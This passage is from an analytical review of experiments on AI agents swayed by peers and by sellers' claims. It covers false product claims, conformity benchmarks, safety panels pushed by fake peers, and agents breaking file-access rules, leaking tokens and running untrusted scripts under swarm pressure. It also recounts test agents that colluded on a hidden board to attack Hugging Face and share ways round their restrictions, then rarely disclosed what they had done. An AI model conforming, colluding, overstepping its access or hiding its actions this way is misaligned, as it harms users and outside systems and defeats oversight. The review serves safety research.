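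In Louck and colleagues' own tests with product listings, false claims changed at most 4 of 59 choices by shopping agents. The agents had to choose by star rating, which they could read in the listings. An earlier study of AP2 used the false claim that the cheaper product had been discontinued, which the agents could not check against the listing. That claim changed 73.3 per cent of choices. When Louck and colleagues reran those scenarios with gpt-oss-120b, it changed 39 of 75. They describe the scenarios as another group's work, but their reference list credits the earlier study to the same three people, so the rerun is not independent confirmation.

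A lie thus seems to work best when the agent has nothing to check it against, though that can't be the whole explanation. Louck and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to choose the package with the more recent date in a particular field. It chose the other package in 45 of 72 cases, sometimes after quoting the dates correctly.

### Where advertising ends

Sellers are supposed to promote their goods, and an agent serves its user better when it learns something true and relevant from an advertisement. Smith and colleagues' distinction between persuasion and deception is a start, but researchers who study markets set the boundary differently.

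Wang and colleagues class as prompt injection any wording that makes a model favour one of several equivalent tools, including emotional language and empty praise. By that standard, most human advertising would be an attack. Nestaas and colleagues regard prompt injection as only one method of manipulation and doubt that anyone can say exactly where acceptable promotion stops. Search companies have long encouraged website owners to use the words that people search for. A model may favour a page that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" because it uses such words, whether or not the claim is true. A search company would have to establish whether it was true before objecting.

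Louck and colleagues ask whether a speaker has standing, meaning the right to make claims about a particular subject, to try to avoid having to judge whether the claims are true. A publisher has standing to describe its own package but not to announce that a competitor's has been abandoned. A software registry can easily apply this rule because it knows who owns each package, but it may be unable to find out whether development has really stopped.

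The rule gives some odd results as a definition of an attack. It would accept the invented restaurant awards in *Magentic Marketplace*, because a restaurant has standing to describe itself, but reject a true warning about a security flaw in a rival's package. It would also reject the real package neo-async, whose description includes the claim that it runs faster than the package it replaces. Louck and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and suggest that registries give recognised security teams the right to warn about other people's packages.

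Standing is therefore more useful for deciding which claims to check than for deciding which sellers have done wrong. A seller that lies about an award cheats the user as badly as one that lies about a competitor, if the lie changes what the agent buys. Empty praise, such as calling a tool the best in the world, is different because it gives the agent no information, and a sensible buyer would ignore it. When a model chooses the tool ten times out of ten because of such praise, most of the fault lies with the model.

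## What happens when several peers say or do the same thing?

A buyer's agent may discount a seller's claim because it comes from one interested party. Agreement among several peers is harder to dismiss. If six agents agree, that is good evidence when they reached the conclusion separately, but not when they all copied it from one message or when an attacker who controls a shared channel wrote all six replies. The agent reading the replies often can't tell which of these happened.

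### Peers with a track record

Soffer and colleagues used Asch's conformity test to compare labels such as "AI" and "human". Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) had already used it in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* to study how the number of peers and their past answers affect a model.

Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions, most of which require reasoning. A script supplies the answers of six peers, and the tested model answers last. In the simplest version, the peers all give the same wrong answer to a single question. In another, they answer five earlier questions correctly before getting the last one wrong, which gives the model a reason to trust them. A third version reverses this, so the peers are wrong five times and then right. The table shows how often, as a percentage, each model missed a question it had answered correctly alone.

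| Model | Peers wrong, no history | Peers wrong after being right | Peers right after being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |

The peers' wrong answer was more persuasive to every model except Gemma 2 when the peers had a good track record, although the difference for Qwen2 was tiny. An attacker could exploit this by first being helpful for a while.

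Weng and colleagues also call the errors in the last column conformity, but there the peers gave the right answer, so a model that answered wrongly was disagreeing with them. They conclude that models learn to doubt peers more easily than to trust them. That may be true, but the model had also just read a long run of wrong answers, which could lower its accuracy even if it did not distrust its peers.

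The number of peers who agreed mattered more than the number of earlier rounds. Llama 3 70B's error rate in the last column fell from 69.9 to 32.6 per cent when three peers agreed instead of six, but only to about 62 per cent when there was one earlier round instead of five. Qwen2 72B, however, adopted the trusted peers' wrong answer more often when one of the six gave the right answer (39.9 per cent of the time) than when all six agreed (about 30 per cent).

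Soffer and colleagues also found that a correct peer sometimes increased conformity, but BenchForm's own result may have an ordinary explanation. To create a dissenter, Weng and colleagues had one peer answer wrongly in the earlier rounds and correctly in the last. The only peer who was right in the last round therefore had the worst record in the group, and the model had good reason to ignore it. With this design, they also never changed the number of agreeing peers without changing the peers' records.

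Agents also follow a majority opinion when its popularity is not evidence for it. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes an experiment with groups of 50 or more agents, where each agent started with one of two arbitrary letters as its opinion. The agents tended to adopt the more popular letter, although neither was better. They may have interpreted the task as an invitation to agree, which would be sensible because it had no right answer.

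### A panel that reads the same message

Some developers ask several models whether a piece of content is safe and take a majority vote, expecting the models to correct one another's mistakes. Suppose each of six reviewers wrongly flags harmless content with probability *p*, and that their mistakes are independent. The panel flags the content if at least four reviewers do, which happens with probability

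*P* = 15*p*⁴(1 − *p*)² + 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶

If each reviewer is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the panel is wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. The benefit disappears when each reviewer is wrong about 65 per cent of the time. If a message pushes every reviewer's error rate above that level, the panel does worse than a single reviewer.

*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested this with six open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. Each model judged items from six collections of safe and unsafe content, first alone and then after reading a message. In the main condition, the message showed six simulated peers giving the wrong verdict. In the control, it showed six peers abstaining. The table shows how often the models flagged harmless content.

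| Condition | Average reviewer (%) | Panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4 | 21.6 |
| Six peers abstain | 56.5 | 43.0 |
| Six peers call the content unsafe | 87.5 | 100.0 |

After the wrong verdict, the panel flagged all 1,483 harmless cases, including a question about the best way to gut a fish. Any three of the six reviewers would have flagged at least 99.6 per cent of them on average. Five of the models probably flagged nearly everything, and only Qwen2.5-32B, which the message hardly affected, sometimes didn't flag a case. Using models from different developers didn't help, because their verdicts all shifted in the same direction.

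In the control, where the models were asked again with six silent peers, the average reviewer's false alarms rose by 20 points, perhaps because the models took the abstentions as a sign that something was wrong. When the peers gave the wrong verdict, false alarms were 51 points higher than in the models' solo answers, but only 31 points higher than in the control. Even those 31 points may not all be due to the peers, since the word "unsafe" might have some effect without a speaker.

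The effect grew with the number of peers and didn't depend on a majority. In a test with four of the reviewers, one peer who called harmless content unsafe raised the rate of changed verdicts by about 12 percentage points. With six such peers, the models changed 96 per cent of their correct verdicts.

The reviewers were much more likely to follow peers who called content unsafe (75.3 per cent of cases) than peers who called it safe (16.8 per cent), although the two figures come from different mixtures of models and items. When peers called harmful content safe, the share that the panel missed rose only from 6.3 to 7.7 per cent. An attacker could therefore use fake peers more easily to get harmless content blocked than to get harmful content approved.

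A fake senior reviewer had a stronger effect on some models. When one such reviewer called harmful content safe, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 99.4 per cent of its correct verdicts and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 75.8 per cent. Two other models abandoned about a third of theirs, and the remaining two abandoned none.

Newer models are not reliably better at resisting wrong peers. Hu and Qu ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models, with about 40 harmless items from each of three collections. Depending on the collection, wrong peers changed 8 to 20 per cent of GPT-4.1 mini's correct verdicts and 12 to 58 per cent of the newer GPT-5.4 mini's.

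A model may also repeat its peers' answer without accepting it. AlphaSignal's *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm’s Wrong One* summarises a University of Waterloo study of GPT-5.4 on programming problems. When the prompt included two simulated auditors with a wrong answer, the model worked out the right answer in its reasoning but gave the auditors' answer in 74 per cent of trials. That looks more like compliance than a changed belief. The title "auditor" may have added to the effect of their agreement, since it implies authority.

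### Arguments and examples

The agents in these tests only had to give an answer. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Viljami Laurmaa describes an experiment on whether teammates can get an agent to break a rule. Laurmaa works for Check Point, which sells security software for agents, and the article ends by promoting it.

Check Point placed an agent on a finance team and asked it for a report. The report required a file from a folder that the agent's instructions told it not to open. To obey, the agent had to flag the problem and leave the report unfinished until someone helped. Ten teammates posted updates on a shared board, which the agent checked before every step. The agent ran on an unnamed frontier model, and the researchers scripted all the teammates' messages. They also adjusted the scenario so that the agent would be undecided, aiming for it to break the rule about 50 per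 cent of the time.

The results come from two series of runs with different baselines. The last column gives the baseline for each result, which is how often the agent opened the folder in the same series when nobody argued with it or changed sides.

| What the teammates did | Agent opened the folder (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction was over and that several of them had read the file | 11 | 33 |
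| Argued that the benefits outweighed the cost | 9 | 33 |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17 | 33 |
| One accepted the rule, then broke it | 48 | 33 |
| Four accepted the rule, then broke it | 74 | 44 |
| Eight accepted the rule, then broke it | 98 | 44 |

All three arguments backfired. When a teammate told the agent that it was choosing the worse option, the agent replied that the rule was "categorical". The teammates who changed sides had a large effect, even though they gave no reasons and asked for nothing.

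The agent opened the folder less often with the insistent teammates, even though they also claimed that several of them had read the file. The results therefore don't show that agents ignore what their peers say and copy what they do. The other teammates may have had a different effect because they had first accepted the rule. Laurmaa suggests that a change of mind looks like a sign of new information, while arguing for a violation from the start is easy to recognise as pressure.

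The agent had also seen an unverified claim that the restriction was no longer in force, which supports this explanation. When colleagues who had respected the rule began to open the folder, the agent could reasonably infer that they had confirmed the claim. To separate the effect of their change of mind from the effect of their example, Check Point would need a condition in which teammates open the folder from the start, without first accepting the rule.

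The 98 per cent figure also depends on how inclined the agent already was to break the rule. An undecided agent is easy to sway either way, and the same eight teammates might have much less effect on an agent that almost never breaks the rule. Compromising one teammate added 15 points, but an attacker had to control eight out of ten, or the board itself, to get the largest effect.

After a teammate had changed sides, the agent committed more than 400 violations and gave no reason for about 90 per cent of them. The roughly 40 explanations it did give cited the claim about the restriction and never a teammate. Weng and colleagues asked models directly why they had given their answers. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the influence of others in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2 72B did so in only 7 of 260. An investigator therefore can't rely on an agent's explanation, whether or not the agent was asked for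 it directly, and needs a record of what the agent had read before it acted.

News that a peer has broken a rule can make an agent either more or less likely to break it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental law required the supplier to have a certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the models were also told that a peer had broken the law and been fined, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier in 92 per cent of trials instead of 8 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash in 80 per cent instead of 12 per cent. In both comparisons, the fine was small and audits were unlikely.

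News that a peer had escaped an audit had a weaker effect. It significantly lowered compliance in only two models, by 41 points in Nemotron 3 Super and 28 in Grok. Several others already complied so rarely under weak enforcement that their compliance could not fall much further. Okamoto and colleagues ran at most 25 trials of each combination, so they could easily have missed a moderate decline.

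In this experiment, an urgent deadline was a greater danger than peers. When an employee mentioned one, each of the 12 models chose a certified supplier in at most 9 per cent of trials, again with a small fine and no added instruction to obey the law. The assistants were also much more open than Check Point's agent, and mentioned the regulation in 96 per cent of 6,743 violations. But they had to write a recommendation to a colleague, whereas Check Point's agent could open the folder without writing to anyone. An assistant can also mention a rule without saying what led it to break it.

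### A demand with an offer attached

Direct demands were more successful in a test by the American company AE Studio in autumn 2026. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports that coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while keeping an access token secret. Twenty-four other agents on a forum had the solution but demanded that each coding agent first post its token and run an untrusted setup script. Over 181 trials, agents posted the token 15 per cent of the time and ran the script 24 per cent of the time. On an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2 per cent and zero.

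The nine models AE Studio tested differed widely, which the averages don't show. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 leaked the most tokens. According to Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, the providers' content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The overall rate therefore depends partly on how many complete trials each model contributed.

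Pressure from outside the forum also made agents more likely to run the script. They ran it in 34 per cent of trials when the researchers said they would be replaced if they failed, and in 19 per cent without that threat. ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026) reports a separate set of 49 runs in which only leftover notes pointed to the forum. Agents opened it in 80 per cent of these runs and signed up in 59 per cent, but only three posted the token and five ran the script.

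The agents rarely volunteered what they had done but usually admitted it when asked. Of the 43 that gave away the token, 8 told the user without prompting and all 43 admitted it when asked. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 volunteered this and 109 admitted it. The 181 trials could not have produced totals this large at the reported rates, so both must include other runs.

This experiment is weak evidence that the size of the group mattered. Unlike the ordinary forum, the swarm had many members who agreed, but it also withheld the solution until the agent provided a token or a script. Neither TechRadar nor Head Topics reports that the ordinary forum asked for either. If it didn't, agents there had little reason to provide them. A single agent offering the same trade might have done as well as 24.

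The offer also helps explain why demands worked here and backfired at Check Point. AE Studio's swarm could withhold something the agent needed. Check Point's teammates could only argue, because the agent could open the folder without their help. Even the teammate who asked for a favour had already helped, so the agent lost nothing by refusing.

The baselines explain more of the difference. Check Point's agent already broke the rule in a third of runs, so an argument could lower that rate by reminding it of the rule and making it more careful. AE Studio's agents almost never posted the token or ran the script on an ordinary forum, so a demand could hardly lower their rate. After the demands, the rates were fairly similar, at 9 to 17 per cent for Check Point and 15 to 24 per cent for AE Studio. The same kind of pressure could have produced both results by persuading some agents and alerting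 others.

The choice of models may matter just as much. Check Point used one leading model, while the leaks in AE Studio's test came mainly from cheaper ones. GPT-6.1-Sol resisted the offer every time, and Check Point's model might have done so too.

### The Hugging Face incident

Both companies had in mind a real case from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a difficult cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

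OpenAI investigated the incident, as did an outside team from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. The outside team reviewed the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. The team found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

In one published passage, an agent recognised that an attack on outside systems went beyond its task, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Laurmaa describes this as a message on the board, whereas Redwood Research presents it as the agent's reasoning. An agent might mention its peers in a message to persuade them, but it has less reason to do so in its own reasoning. If Redwood is right, the passage is therefore more direct evidence of peer influence than anything Check Point's agent wrote.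 But the agent gave two reasons, and it might have continued only because the task was impossible.

Some agents also gave up their own chances of passing to help the group. According to the investigators' account in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, agents pressed one another to risk failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something useful. Several volunteers ended their runs early. A wish to pass the test can explain why an agent would use a peer's discovery, but not why it would sacrifice its own result. These cases are therefore the best evidence from the incident that peers changed what agents did.

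Redwood suggests that training models to work as subagents may have given them a strong drive to help other agents. A misbehaving agent could then recruit others by asking for help, or just by setting an example. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that the agents came to see themselves as part of a collective. In the published excerpts, agents that had just discovered the board wrote about "other agents", while others wrote about a "swarm". But one agent decided to help a peer even though "our task doesn't benefit", which fits Redwood's explanation better. In a discussion of the post, its author agrees and says that the full transcripts would be needed to tell which explanation matters more.

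The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents also used techniques others had posted on the board, and may have failed without them. An agent already willing to break the rules might have joined only when a peer showed it how. In that case, the peer would have supplied information without changing the agent's attitude to the rules.

These numbers aren't enough to tell the explanations apart. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack, but that fraction doesn't measure how many the board persuaded. Some of the other 500 may have finished their task or used up their budget before they could join. The agents that never found the board aren't a fair comparison, since those that found it may already have been looking for a way round the test. Because all the agents faced similar problems, many could also have made the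 same choice independently.

The outside investigators also had limited access to OpenAI's systems, according to the computer scientist David Duvenaud. He is quoted in Denar's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, which draws on a report in *Science Focus*.

*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes an earlier incident, in mid-June, in which OpenAI's agents used an obscure German wiki to ask one another for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. Their activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company intervened. The earlier incident makes it less likely that the July board was a fluke, but it has the same limits as evidence, since nobody knows what those agents would have done without the wiki.

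OpenAI could test whether the peers' example influenced the agents by restarting copies of them, in a closed simulation, from just before they first read the board. Some copies would see the original messages, and others would see only the technical information, with every mention of what peers were doing removed. If fewer of the second group joined an attack, the difference would show how much the peers' example had mattered.

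## How should these effects be measured?

The test suggested for the Hugging Face incident would work because only one thing differs between the two groups of agents. Other claims about influence between agents need the same kind of comparison. An experimenter can show that agents obey peers more than users only by also having a user make the same request. Showing that a majority swayed an agent requires also presenting the same wrong answer without the majority.

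### The same request from a user and from a peer

If an agent obeys a peer more often than its user, the difference could have several causes, because in an ordinary system a peer's request differs from a user's in more than the sender. The peer's request often arrives as a tool result instead of in a user turn, after several turns of conversation, and under a system prompt that tells the agent to cooperate with its peers.

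A fair test keeps the request, the system prompt, the tools and the number of turns identical. It varies the sender's label and the message's position independently, which gives four conditions. The invented percentages below show how often an agent runs a dangerous command.

| Sender's label | In a user turn (%) | In a tool result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| User | 20 | 38 |
| Peer agent | 22 | 40 |

An experimenter who compared only the usual cases, a user in a user turn (20 per cent) and a peer in a tool result (40 per cent), would conclude that agents obey peers twice as often as users. The full table shows that the label adds 2 percentage points and the position adds 18. If the label mattered only in tool results, the difference between the rows would be larger in the second column.

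A tool result can realistically be labelled as the user's, since an agent may fetch its user's emails or saved notes. To keep the number of turns equal, the agent can check for messages and then receive a user turn in both versions. In one version, the tool returns the request and the user turn only says to continue. In the other, the tool returns nothing new and the user turn contains the request. Adding a third label, for a stranger, would show whether the agent gives peers any special standing or simply obeys anyone who writes to it.

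*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) used a similar design, but none of its senders was a peer agent. The researchers gave 14 open-weight models sets of conflicting instructions, such as five ways to write the names of data fields. They placed the same sentence in a system message, a user message, a tool result or a saved note, and varied the order and the labels. A program then checked which instruction each of the nearly 1.9 million replies followed.

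Order alone made a large difference. When two conflicting lines shared a message, models followed the first in 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that followed either line, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. When the lines were in separate messages, models followed the first in 23 to 63 per cent. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, a policy at the start of the conversation prevailed 6 to 49 percentage points less often in the system message than as identically labelled text in a user message, although the instruction hierarchy gives system messages priority.

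Even this experiment didn't fully separate a message's role from its position in the text. The chat software also puts the tool descriptions in the system message, so moving the policy changed its position relative to them. The disadvantage disappeared in tasks about output format, which had no such tools.

The measured rate also depends on the denominator. Laddha and colleagues found that when the developer's instruction conflicted with another, gpt-oss-20b followed the developer's in 63 per cent of the replies that followed one of the instructions, but in 35 per cent of all usable replies. The model often took no action. Experimenters who test dangerous requests should report separately how often the agent complied, refused and did nothing.

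The effect of position varies in direction between models, so an experimenter can't correct for it with a figure from another model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that moving a block of 160 rules, unchanged, from the system prompt to the user turn raised Claude Haiku's compliance by 6.6 points, lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7 points, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Both shifts are larger than the 5.6-point difference that Soffer and colleagues found between peers labelled as AI and as human, so a careless change of position could hide an effect of the label or be mistaken for one.

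### How many runs are enough

Suppose an agent complies with a user in 20 per cent of runs and with a peer in 30 per cent. An experimenter wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of runs needed in each condition is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

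where *p*₁ is 0.2, *p*₂ is 0.3 and *p̄* is their average, 0.25. The top of the fraction comes to about 2.93 and the bottom to 0.01, so each condition needs about 293 runs.

In the two-by-two design, each label appears in two of the four conditions, so about 147 runs per condition are enough to detect a 10-point effect of the label averaged over both positions. Detecting a 10-point difference in the label's effect between positions takes roughly four times as many. Detecting a rise from 5 to 7 per cent, about the size of the effect of rank that Vijjini and colleagues found, takes about 2,200 runs per condition.

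Recording only one yes or no for each model gives much less information. At the rates above, the agent would refuse the user and obey the peer in 24 per cent of paired runs (0.8 × 0.3), and do the reverse in 14 per cent (0.2 × 0.7). An agent that complied with everyone half the time would show the first pattern in 25 per cent of pairs, even though it did not favour peers. An experimenter who ran one pair per model would need nearly 300 models to detect the 10-point difference.

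Some experimenters might try several times and record a yes if any attempt succeeds. An agent that complies in 20 per cent of runs would then have a 67 per cent chance of getting a yes within five attempts, so the number of models counted as vulnerable would depend on how many attempts the experimenter made. A table of yeses and noes can still show that an attack is possible, and if nearly every model refused the user and obeyed the peer, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the table couldn't show how much more often any model obeyed the peer than the user, or whether the label caused the difference.

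Repeating an experiment helps show how much results from small samples vary. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested whether an agent would give its surplus to another agent running on the same model. The agent gave its surplus in 75 per cent of sessions at first, and in 67.5 per cent when the researchers ran 40 more. The second result is compatible with a true rate between about 52 and 80 per cent, so the two results don't conflict.

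An experimenter who wants a general conclusion has to test many requests, each in every condition, because repeating a single request can't show how an agent responds to others.

### Removing the speaker

The experiments on conformity don't separate the effect of peers from the effect of repetition. When six peers give a wrong answer, the model also reads that answer six times. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) separated the two by keeping the wrong answer and removing the mention of peers.

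The experiment covered six small open-weight models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and seven sets of questions. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, read a block of inserted text and answered again. The text usually consisted of six lines asserting the wrong option that the model had ranked highest. In the speaker-free condition, each line just stated the answer. In the others, the lines came from numbered people, from named people who sounded fairly sure, or from a panel of expert professors. The software always took the model's most probable answer, so random variation couldn't explain a change. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

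| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned (%) |
|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3 |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7 |
| Wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5 |
| Wrong answer, numbered people | 57.4 |
| Wrong answer, named people | 66.8 |
| Wrong answer, expert panel | 79.4 |

The wrong answer had most of its effect even when it wasn't attributed to anyone. Attributing it to numbered people reduced its effect, and attributing it to experts added 12.9 points. Rewording each line barely changed the result without a speaker (65.9 per cent), so exact repetition wasn't the cause. When the lines asserted an option that didn't exist, the rate fell to 15.2 per cent.

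Hu and Qu also varied the number of lines for two of the models. One bare assertion changed 91.6 per cent of correct answers, while one named speaker changed 51.3 per cent. With six lines, repeating the same bare assertion changed 74.7 per cent, while six different speakers changed 62.7 per cent. If the effect depended on how many speakers agreed, the six speakers should have changed more answers than the repeated assertion.

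These results weaken some earlier claims about conformity more than others. Weng and colleagues never presented the wrong answer without peers, so their rates can't show how much the peers mattered. Similarly, if each extra peer repeats the answer, the repetition could explain why larger groups seem to exert more pressure. Comparisons between labels are more reliable. Soffer and colleagues' models read identical answers labelled as coming from AI or human peers, so the 5.6-point difference must come from the labels. But even their unlabelled condition mentioned other participants, so it doesn't measure the effect of the answers alone.

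The speaker-free figure of 66.5 per cent overstates the effect of the wrong answer. When the six bare lines stated the correct answer, models that had initially given that answer still abandoned it in 25.7 per cent of cases. The lines suggested no alternative, so the inserted text must have disrupted the models' answers in some other way. Subtracting 25.7 from 66.5 leaves 40.8 points, which is a better estimate of the effect of the stated answer itself. The same calculation gives 63.7 points for the expert panel, so by this measure the experts added 22.9 points rather than 12.9.

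A model might also attribute a bare line to the user who asked the question. Deleting the peers would then replace them with the user, which could explain why the bare line was more persuasive than one attributed to "Person 3". Hu and Qu's best evidence against this explanation is that the wrong answer still changed 67.7 per cent of correct answers when it appeared in a corrupted log file, which a user would not seem to be endorsing.

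Each experiment needs its own speaker-free condition, with the same models and questions. Researchers shouldn't subtract the 66.5 per cent figure from other studies' results, because it is several times the total conformity that Soffer and colleagues found and comes from small models that answered without reasoning.

### What a flip rate mixes together

A model that changes its answer after an objection may have given in, or it may have found a mistake. The flip rate, which is the share of answers changed, doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and each changes 30 answers when a peer disagrees, a flip rate of 30 per cent. The first corrects 25 mistakes and abandons 5 right answers, so its score rises to 80. The second corrects 5 mistakes and abandons 25 right answers, so its score falls to 40.

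Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied such changes in conversations with users. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to. They tested 11 commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 replays. Each replay contained a question, an answer already given (usually the model's own), a single line from the user and a request for a final answer. In the matched control, they deleted only the user's line. They then subtracted the rate of changed answers without the line from the rate with it.

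The control matters because some models change their answers when simply asked again. On the hardest arithmetic questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26 per cent of the time, while three other models did so at most 1.1 per cent of the time. An uncorrected flip rate would make Haiku look much more susceptible than it is.

The arithmetic questions also had known answers, so Huang and Zhang could tell whether a model had corrected a mistake or given up a right answer. The model had to follow two counters through many rounds and say whether one of them ended above a threshold. When a user claimed to be fairly confident of the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51.1 points more often than right ones. It showed some calculation in only 15 per cent of replies when there was no objection. After most of the polite objections, it did so in 70 to 91 per cent, and the great majority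 of those replies reached the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. In one reply it wrote that it would recalculate, but it showed no calculation and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

A low flip rate is not always good. Hu and Qu's models corrected 63.1 per cent of their wrong answers when the inserted lines gave the right answer. A defence that made the models ignore such lines would also have prevented those corrections.

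The measured effect also depends on how the objection is worded. On 240 short moral cases, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user said the answer didn't seem right. For Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Across ten models, the rankings by these two kinds of objection were almost unrelated, so testing only one kind can't identify the most easily influenced model. Huang and Zhang didn't treat either verdict on a moral case as correct, so their results show how often the objections changed verdicts but not whether theverdicts improved. The same limit applies to choices between products when neither is clearly better.

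### Attempts to influence and instructions to influence

When an experimenter tells one agent to threaten another, the agent may refuse. Smith and colleagues therefore estimated two effects in the three settings where a target reviewed an influencer's proposals. For the first, they compared all runs in which the influencer received the instruction with runs in which it didn't. For the second, they kept only runs in which the influencer tried the assigned method without breaking its other rules.

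A company that wants to know what happens when somebody gives a peer hostile instructions needs the estimate over all runs, because the peer may refuse. Something like the estimate from the selected runs is more useful for learning how well threats work once an agent makes them. For coercion, the instruction raised approvals by 5.9 percentage points over all runs and by 13.1 points among the selected runs.

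Smith and colleagues assigned the instruction before each run began, so the influencer's behaviour could not change which group a run belonged to in the first comparison. In the second, that behaviour determines which runs are kept. Only 20 per cent of the coercion runs passed the filter, compared with 91 per cent of the baseline runs. The Claude models almost never made threats, so almost all the runs in the filtered sample used other models as influencers.

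A third method uses all the runs to estimate the complier average causal effect. It divides the instruction's effect on approvals by its effect on the rate of threats. The instruction to coerce raised approvals by 5.9 percentage points and threats by 61.6, so the estimated effect of a threat is 5.9/61.6, or just under 10 points. This assumes that the instruction affects the target only through the threat. Smith and colleagues found that this doesn't quite hold, because runs with the instruction but no threat also had more approvals than the baseline. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to about 6 points, less than half the figure from the selected runs.

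Some of those additional approvals probably come from a flaw in the design. A baseline run ended at the target's first decision, whether it approved or rejected the proposal. A run with an instruction to influence the target ended early only if the target approved, so after a rejection the target could decide again, for up to four decisions in total.

The possible bias is large. The target approved 7.7 per cent of baseline proposals. If each decision were an independent draw with that probability, four chances would produce at least one approval in

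1 − (1 − 0.077)⁴ ≈ 27 per cent

of runs. That is a rise of almost 20 points without any influence, about as large as the effect that Smith and colleagues report for persuasion. The real bias is probably smaller, because a target that has just rejected a proposal will tend to reject it again if nothing has changed. The experiment can't show how much smaller. A baseline in which the influencer neutrally resubmits the proposal the same number of times would remove the problem.

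The second estimate also depends on another model to identify attempts. Human readers confirmed 77 per cent of the grading model's "attempted persuasion" labels, but only 43 per cent of its "refusal" labels. The readers agreed with one another only 68 per cent of the time on such questions, so some of the disagreement comes from the definitions.

### Scripted and live peers

Soffer and colleagues wrote the peer agents' answers in advance, while Smith and colleagues let two models talk freely. A script ensures that every target reads the same words, which is essential for comparing labels. But a scripted peer can't answer a question or change its argument when the first one fails, so a scripted test may understate what a determined attacker could do.

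A live peer makes the cause of a change in the target harder to identify. In the three review settings, influencers told only to persuade made a false claim in 57 per cent of runs, even though their instructions forbade it. Changing the label on a live peer can also change the whole conversation, because the target replies differently and the peer then adjusts to those replies. One solution is to record a live peer's message and replay it to fresh copies of the target under different labels. This works for only one message at a time, because the peer's next recorded message may not fit the target's new reply.

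Scripted tests often copy famous experiments that are described in models' training data. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, repeated Asch's line test with five scripted peers and varied whether the system prompt named the experiment. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but did so in 83.3 per cent of trials when the prompt mentioned an Asch replication. When strings of invented symbols replaced the lines, the model conformed in 39.2 per cent of trials if the prompt named the experiment. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed under either description.

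In the responses that conformed, gpt-oss-120B gave the right answer and then overrode it, as if it were playing a participant. Bose suggests that some reported conformity may have the same cause. Role-playing can't explain all of it, because models also adopt wrong answers in tests that don't mention an experiment, and the familiar line test alone didn't trigger the behaviour here. But Soffer and colleagues told their models that they were "taking part in a group study", which is between Bose's two descriptions. Repeating their test as an ordinary work task would show whether that phrase mattered.

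### What agents say and what they do

Asking an agent what it would do is easy, but its answer may not match its actions. Louck and colleagues found such a mismatch when a model had to install a software package instead of naming one.

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) judged agents by the state in which they left a set of simulated apps. A program checked the apps' databases to see whether the agent had done what the user asked. Each task had a clean version and versions with added problems. In one task, the user had chosen a new password, and in the altered version a contact emailed to suggest a different one. The instruction and the correct result were the same in both versions, so the clean one served as a baseline.

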